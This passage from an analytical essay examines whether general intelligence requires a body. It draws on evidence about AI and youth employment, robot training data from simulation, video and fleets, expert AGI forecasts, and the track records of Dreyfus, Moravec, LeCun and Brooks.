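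The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in August 2026, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In the first version of their study, from 2025, older workers in the same jobs had no similar decline in employment. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggested that models can replace what people learn from books more easily than what they learn from years of practice.

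Remote work is a competing explanation for the decline. People can do most of the exposed jobs from home, and beginners learn less from colleagues they seldom meet. Natalia Emanuel and colleagues found that junior software engineers got more comments on their code when they sat near their teammates. An employer whose staff work from home may therefore prefer to hire people who already know the job. The 2025 study still found the decline after leaving out jobs that suit remote work, which counts against this explanation, but the exposed jobs that remain are fewer and less typical. High interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may also have contributed.

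Freelance work is changing in ways that a count of jobs would miss. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand is shifting between services and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but the result fits the task model, in which cheaper production can create work as well as remove it.

Effects on the whole American economy are hard to see. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is a small number compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers usually lay off each month. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, gives an unemployment rate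 of 4.03 per cent, the lowest since January 2025, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000. The technology has nonetheless spread quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, give one reason why good test results have not led to more job losses. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index consist of well-defined, self-contained projects, so even a high score would not mean that a machine could do a whole job. For example, the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients and work whose results take a long time to appear.

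### Desks and building sites

The index also leaves out physical work, where language models have had much less effect. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania rated occupations in 2023 and found no tasks that a language model would substantially speed up for dishwashers, stonemasons or motorcycle mechanics. In the 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, employment fell among young software developers but grew among young health aides.

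Even physical jobs involve some desk work. Suppose each repair a plumber does takes ten tasks of equal length, three of which are preparing the quote, ordering parts and sending the bill. If software did those three perfectly, the plumber would still have to do the other seven, and could complete at most 10/7 (about 1.4) times as many repairs. An accounts clerk whose ten tasks are all on a computer has no physical work to limit how much software could take over.

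Machines without any general intelligence displaced physical workers long before they threatened clerks' jobs, which weakens the support this pattern seems to give the embodiment requirement. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now, largely because of tractors, harvesters and other narrow machines. Such machines work well where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them, with flat fields, straight rows or a conveyor belt that brings every part to the same place. A plumber is harder to replace because every old house is different, and robots are only beginning to work in unfamiliar homes.

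Driverless taxis show that a narrow machine can sometimes manage without such arrangements. Waymo's cars carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities, and deal with roadworks, cyclists and pedestrians who step out without looking. They have senses and can move, but they can't use what they have learned to load a dishwasher. Waymo spent more than fifteen years on this one task, and it uses detailed street maps and staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. The same approach might work for other physical jobs that are as common and uniform as driving, but it would be very expensive to repeat for each of the thousands of small repairs that a plumber or mechanic does.

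## What each view implies for the next few years

Waymo took more than fifteen years to automate one kind of physical work, driving. Someone who expects machines to stay narrow assumes that other kinds will also be slow to automate. But even if general intelligence needs a body, that doesn't imply a timeline, because engineers might supply one by 2029.

To get from "general intelligence needs a body" to "machines will stay narrow for now", a forecaster has to add three premises:

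1. Simulated bodies and recorded video can't replace real bodies.
2. Robots can't gather the experience they need quickly.
3. AI without a body can't do much to speed up the building of AI with one.

The forecast needs all three premises, because each one rules out a quick way to build a machine with the right experience. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Any doubt about the requirement itself lowers the figure further. The causal reading of "requires" makes the forecast even harder to defend, because a company could train one network with a body and then copy it.

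The argument about emotion depends on a similar premise, that nobody will soon build working equivalents of emotion. This premise is no safer than the others, because simple drives and value functions already exist.

### Whether simulation and video will do

Robots can already learn to walk in simulation. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, practically every company that makes humanoid robots trains them to walk this way. The startup Skild trained a model in simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the model could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half.

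Handling objects is harder. In a 2017 experiment, according to Understanding AI, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. A robot that starts with random movements almost never drives in a nail, so it gets no reward to learn from. When the researchers gave points for partial steps, the robot learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly, partly because the simulator got friction slightly wrong. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours.

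More recently, the Allen Institute for AI trained a model on 5,704 hours of simulated movement in 94,200 different settings. The model then worked on a real robot for tasks such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers didn't test it on cloth, food or parts that fit tightly together, and they consider handling these an open problem. Most of the experts interviewed by Understanding AI doubted that simulation would be enough.

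Video of people at work helps too. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Robots Learn Skills from 20,854 Hours of Human Video* describes an Nvidia project in which robots' performance rose steadily with the amount of human video in their training. The startup Rhoda AI says of its own product that learning from internet video cut the robot data it needs from more than 10,000 hours to between 8 and 10 hours (Koetsier, *Rhoda AI*).

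The claim that simulation and video aren't enough to teach physical skills is false for walking and looks increasingly doubtful for handling rigid objects. It still has good support for handling soft objects and fitting parts closely together, which make up much of cooking, laundry, nursing and repair.

### How long a fleet of robots would need

A child sleeps about 13 hours a day on average over its first four years, so it is awake for roughly 16,000 hours (4 × 365 × 11). The table compares this with some of the largest data collections of 2026. The figures come from City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*, O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026), Generalist, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) and Understanding AI.

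| Collection | Who did the moving | Hours | Multiple of a child's 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maniformer | People with wearable devices | Over 1,000,000 | 62 |
| Nvidia's Human-1M (a tenth of it public) | People, with head and hand tracking | 1,000,000 | 62 |
| Generalist | People with wearable devices | Over 500,000 | 31 |
| Xiaomi, handheld grippers | People | Over 100,000 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, robots | Robots | Over 7,200 | 0.5 |
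| ABC-130K, the largest open robot collection | Robots | 3,500 | 0.2 |

Nearly all the recorded movement is by people, because recording a person is much cheaper than running a robot. Collections of human recordings are growing fast. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* (2026) reports that Build AI's collection of first-person video grew from 10,000 hours in November 2025 to about a million in April 2026. Robot recordings are still scarce, and several well-known open collections have only 500 or 600 hours each, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026).

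If robots had to gather the experience themselves, the number of days would be

$$T = \frac{N}{F \times h}$$

where *N* is the number of hours wanted, *F* the number of robots and *h* the useful hours each robot records per day. Suppose each robot runs for 16 hours a day and half of what it records is worth keeping, so *h* is 8. The last row uses an estimate by the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who told The Robot Report that a person would need about 100,000 years to read a language model's training text. That comes to 877 million hours if the person never stops reading.

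| Amount of experience | 100 robots | 1,000 robots | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's waking hours by age four | 20 days | 2 days | Under an hour |
| One million hours | 3.4 years | 4 months | Just over a day |
| Time to read a language model's text | 3,000 years | 300 years | 3 years |

It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how long robots would take to collect 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. It assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second but wastes most of its time, and arrives at 70,000 robot-years. With a fleet of 1,000 robots, and ten years of simulation and ten years of human video added for every year of robot data, the estimate falls to 0.7 years. But the calculation divides by ten twice, when the two additions should be summed. One robot-year plus ten years of each is 21 years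 of data, not 100, so the answer should be 70,000 ÷ (1,000 × 21), or about 3.3 years. The post estimates that running the fleet for a year would cost about a billion dollars, which large technology companies can afford.

How long it takes to gather robot experience therefore depends on how much a robot needs. If a child's waking hours were enough, a fleet of 1,000 robots could collect that much in a weekend and pool it in one network. If robots need as much experience as language models needed text, today's fleets are far too small.

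The existing collections suggest that robots need more than additional hours of recordings. Several companies have dozens of times as many hours as a child has lived by the age of four, yet no robot can use its hands as well as a four-year-old. Evolution gives the child a head start. The child also feels what it touches and chooses what to try next, whereas most of the recordings include little or no touch data and show someone else's choices. People who think intelligence requires a body can reasonably point to this difference, although less efficient learning methods would also explain the gap in skill.

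Training data also needs variety, because a thousand robots packing the same box for a year would teach a network little about kitchens. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* predicts that working robots will eventually become the largest source of data, but notes that few do real work now, and those few repeat the same task under the same conditions.

More data still helps. Xiaomi's researchers trained the same model on different shares of about 20,000 hours of recordings. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours, its predictions on new recordings improved and then got worse as it began to memorise the examples. With 10,000 hours or more, the predictions kept improving. Adding data made a bigger difference than enlarging the model.

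A large stock of human recordings may also reduce the robot data needed for each new task. In April 2026 Generalist reported an average success rate of 99 per cent on a set of tasks such as folding boxes, with about one hour of robot data for each. Without the earlier training on human recordings, the average was 19 per cent. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August, describes a later model that could attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, and 83 per cent of the time after brief training on five minutes of data. Generalist sells these models and chose the tasks, and it says that success rates on some other tasks are below 99 per cent. But if independent tests confirm the results, slow data collection will be a much smaller obstacle.

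### Help from machines without bodies

Before Xiaomi's model could learn from its 100,000 hours of recordings, a vision-language model with no body described in words what was happening in them. This took about two weeks. A person watching at normal speed for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years.

Language models can also write the rules that score a simulated robot. Writing rules that give points for partial steps, as in the hammering experiment, normally takes engineers a lot of work. In 2023 researchers at Nvidia, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere had GPT-4 write such rules as computer code, test them in simulation and revise them. Its rules beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of the 29 simulated tasks.

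AI without a body can therefore already speed up the building of AI with one, but nobody knows by how much. Someone still has to make robot hands, test them until they wear out and redesign them. At one grasp every three seconds, a test of a million grasps takes 35 days, no matter how good the program that designed the hand is. A company can test many designs at once, but it can't shorten each test much. The physical part of the job limits the total gain, as it does for the plumber whose paperwork a program takes over.

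### Who expects what

Many forecasts of AGI leave out physical work, so they could come true without settling whether machines can match an animal.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its panel in April and May 2026. The survey asked about a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier. Combining these figures gives a chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a median date of 2047.

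The panel may be too cautious. It also forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which also leaves out physical work. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then design robots, which converted car factories produce in large numbers. The scenario therefore depends on AI without bodies greatly speeding up robot building. It was never a firm prediction, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had a median forecast of about 2028 when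 it came out and about 2030 by that November. FutureSearch reports that he and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn world models from video and other sensory data, and left Meta to start a company that builds them, so he too is an interested party. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the present kind of language model in three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. His standard for intelligence includes competence in the physical world, and he often points out that no robot is as capable as a house cat. But he doesn't think a machine needs a body of its own to learn a world model.

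In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that agents would soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions and much less from human data. They gave no date for AGI and no definition that settles whether it includes physical work. Their examples range from proving theorems to monitoring someone's health over months, so the experience can be digital. That puts them closer to Ma and Narayanan, who think grounding is enough, than to those who think general intelligence requires a body.

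Robot developers have the largest financial stake in physical work and make the boldest predictions. Generalist is aiming for "physical AGI", meaning mastery of all physical work, but gives no date. Maniformer expects its collection to grow to 10 million hours and then 100 million. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) mentions the head of a humanoid robot company who predicted that such robots would be in 10 per cent of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, and Brooks points out that no technology has ever spread nearly so fast. Tesla's record is also a reason for caution. Elon Musk said in 2024 that more than 1,000 of its Optimus robots would probably be working at the company in 2025, but in January 2026 he said that its factories weren't yet using them in any material way.

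### How earlier forecasts turned out

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the first prominent critic to argue that computers would fail because they had no bodies. In 1965 he noted that no chess program could yet play at even amateur level, and two years later a program from MIT beat him. He said he had only described the state of the art. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that good players see which part of the board matters without following rules, and that computers had nothing equivalent. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion by a different method, examining about 200 million positions a second.

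Dreyfus's opponents were no better at predicting dates. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Dreyfus was also right that programs built from explicit rules would not acquire common sense. By 1992 he thought neural networks were more promising, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs, emotions and kind of body. This is close to the embodiment requirement, and language models are the best test of it so far. They generalise much as people do across a great deal of writing and reasoning, though some of their mistakes, such as giving the usual amount of something instead of the amount shown in a picture, are unlike those of any adult.

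In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec expected general-purpose robots with roughly the intelligence of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040. He correctly expected cheap computers to match his estimate of the human brain's computing power in the 2020s, as high-end graphics cards for home computers now do. But the robots are well behind schedule. He also had the order wrong, since he expected only the last generation to reason well, and machines learned to do that before anyone could sell a robot with the intelligence of a mouse.

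In January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and he wrongly predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. ChatGPT came out that November, and models of its generation could say what happens to the object.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. In his January 2026 scorecard, he judges that they have held up well but were slightly too optimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he settles the last ones due before 2030, some of them early. For example, he had predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He now counts this as correct because nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of these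 tasks.

Brooks's score is less impressive than it sounds. Most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they come true if it never happens. He also scores them himself. He predicted that a driverless taxi service able to take passengers between any two points in part of a major American city would arrive no earlier than 2032, but Waymo already runs one. Brooks puts driverless taxis in a special category for achievements that look like what he predicted but aren't what companies promised, because people still help Waymo's cars remotely. That is a fair point about the technology, but the prediction is wrong if read literally. He did expect a new "big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models.

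Two of Brooks's open predictions concern robots more directly. He expects no product before 2030 that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, and says he has not seen even a laboratory demonstration of one. He also predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036. It would be easy to recognise a home robot that met his description, but people could easily disagree about what counts as "pathetic". Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company makes mobile warehouse robots that don't rely on humanoid hands.

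### What would tell the views apart

Dreyfus and Brooks could both defend predictions that seemed to have failed by explaining what they had really meant. To avoid this, supporters of each view should say now what they would accept as evidence against it. The table shows what three views imply for 2027 to 2029. The entries are inferences, since few supporters have made such detailed predictions.

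| | Embodiment required | Grounding enough | Many narrow machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | Machines do more tasks, but people deal with unfamiliar ones | One system learns most digital jobs by practising them | Firms use a separate system for each kind of job |
| Homes | Robots learn new chores only after much practice with real or simulated bodies | Digital work advances first, and chores may stay difficult | Each robot does one or two chores |
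| Factories | Robots become flexible as they gain senses and experience | Programs plan production and write the robots' code, but hands lag behind | Engineers set up a specialised machine for each step |
| Laboratories | Programs analyse results, and people choose and perform the experiments | Programs choose experiments and run them on automated equipment | Programs such as AlphaFold each do one step |

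The view that general intelligence requires a body would be hard to defend if a system that had never controlled a real or simulated body ran a small online business for a year as well as a competent person. The system would have to deal with problems nobody had prepared it for, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a change in the law. This test combines Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent with the kind of work Elliot failed at.

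A direct comparison could count against the view that grounding is enough. Researchers would give one copy of a network 100,000 hours of practice with robots and another copy the same amount of extra practice with software, then test both on unfamiliar desk jobs. If the copy trained on robots did clearly better, and the result held up with other networks, that would mean a body gives a system something that digital practice doesn't. The little evidence available points against this. Xiaomi's researchers kept mixing ordinary pictures and text into their robot training so that the network wouldn't lose what it already knew, though they weren't trying to improve its other abilities.

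The view that many narrow machines will do the work would be wrong if companies found it cheaper to give each new task to one general system than to build or buy a specialised one. This is already happening in much of desk work, but the question is unsettled for physical work. If a robot model could learn an unfamiliar chore in an unfamiliar home from one demonstration, and then do it as reliably as a specialised machine, that would count against the view for physical work too. Generalist's result of 59 per cent on short tasks is far from that.

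All three views are consistent with further job losses and with a video of a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, so neither would help to decide between them.
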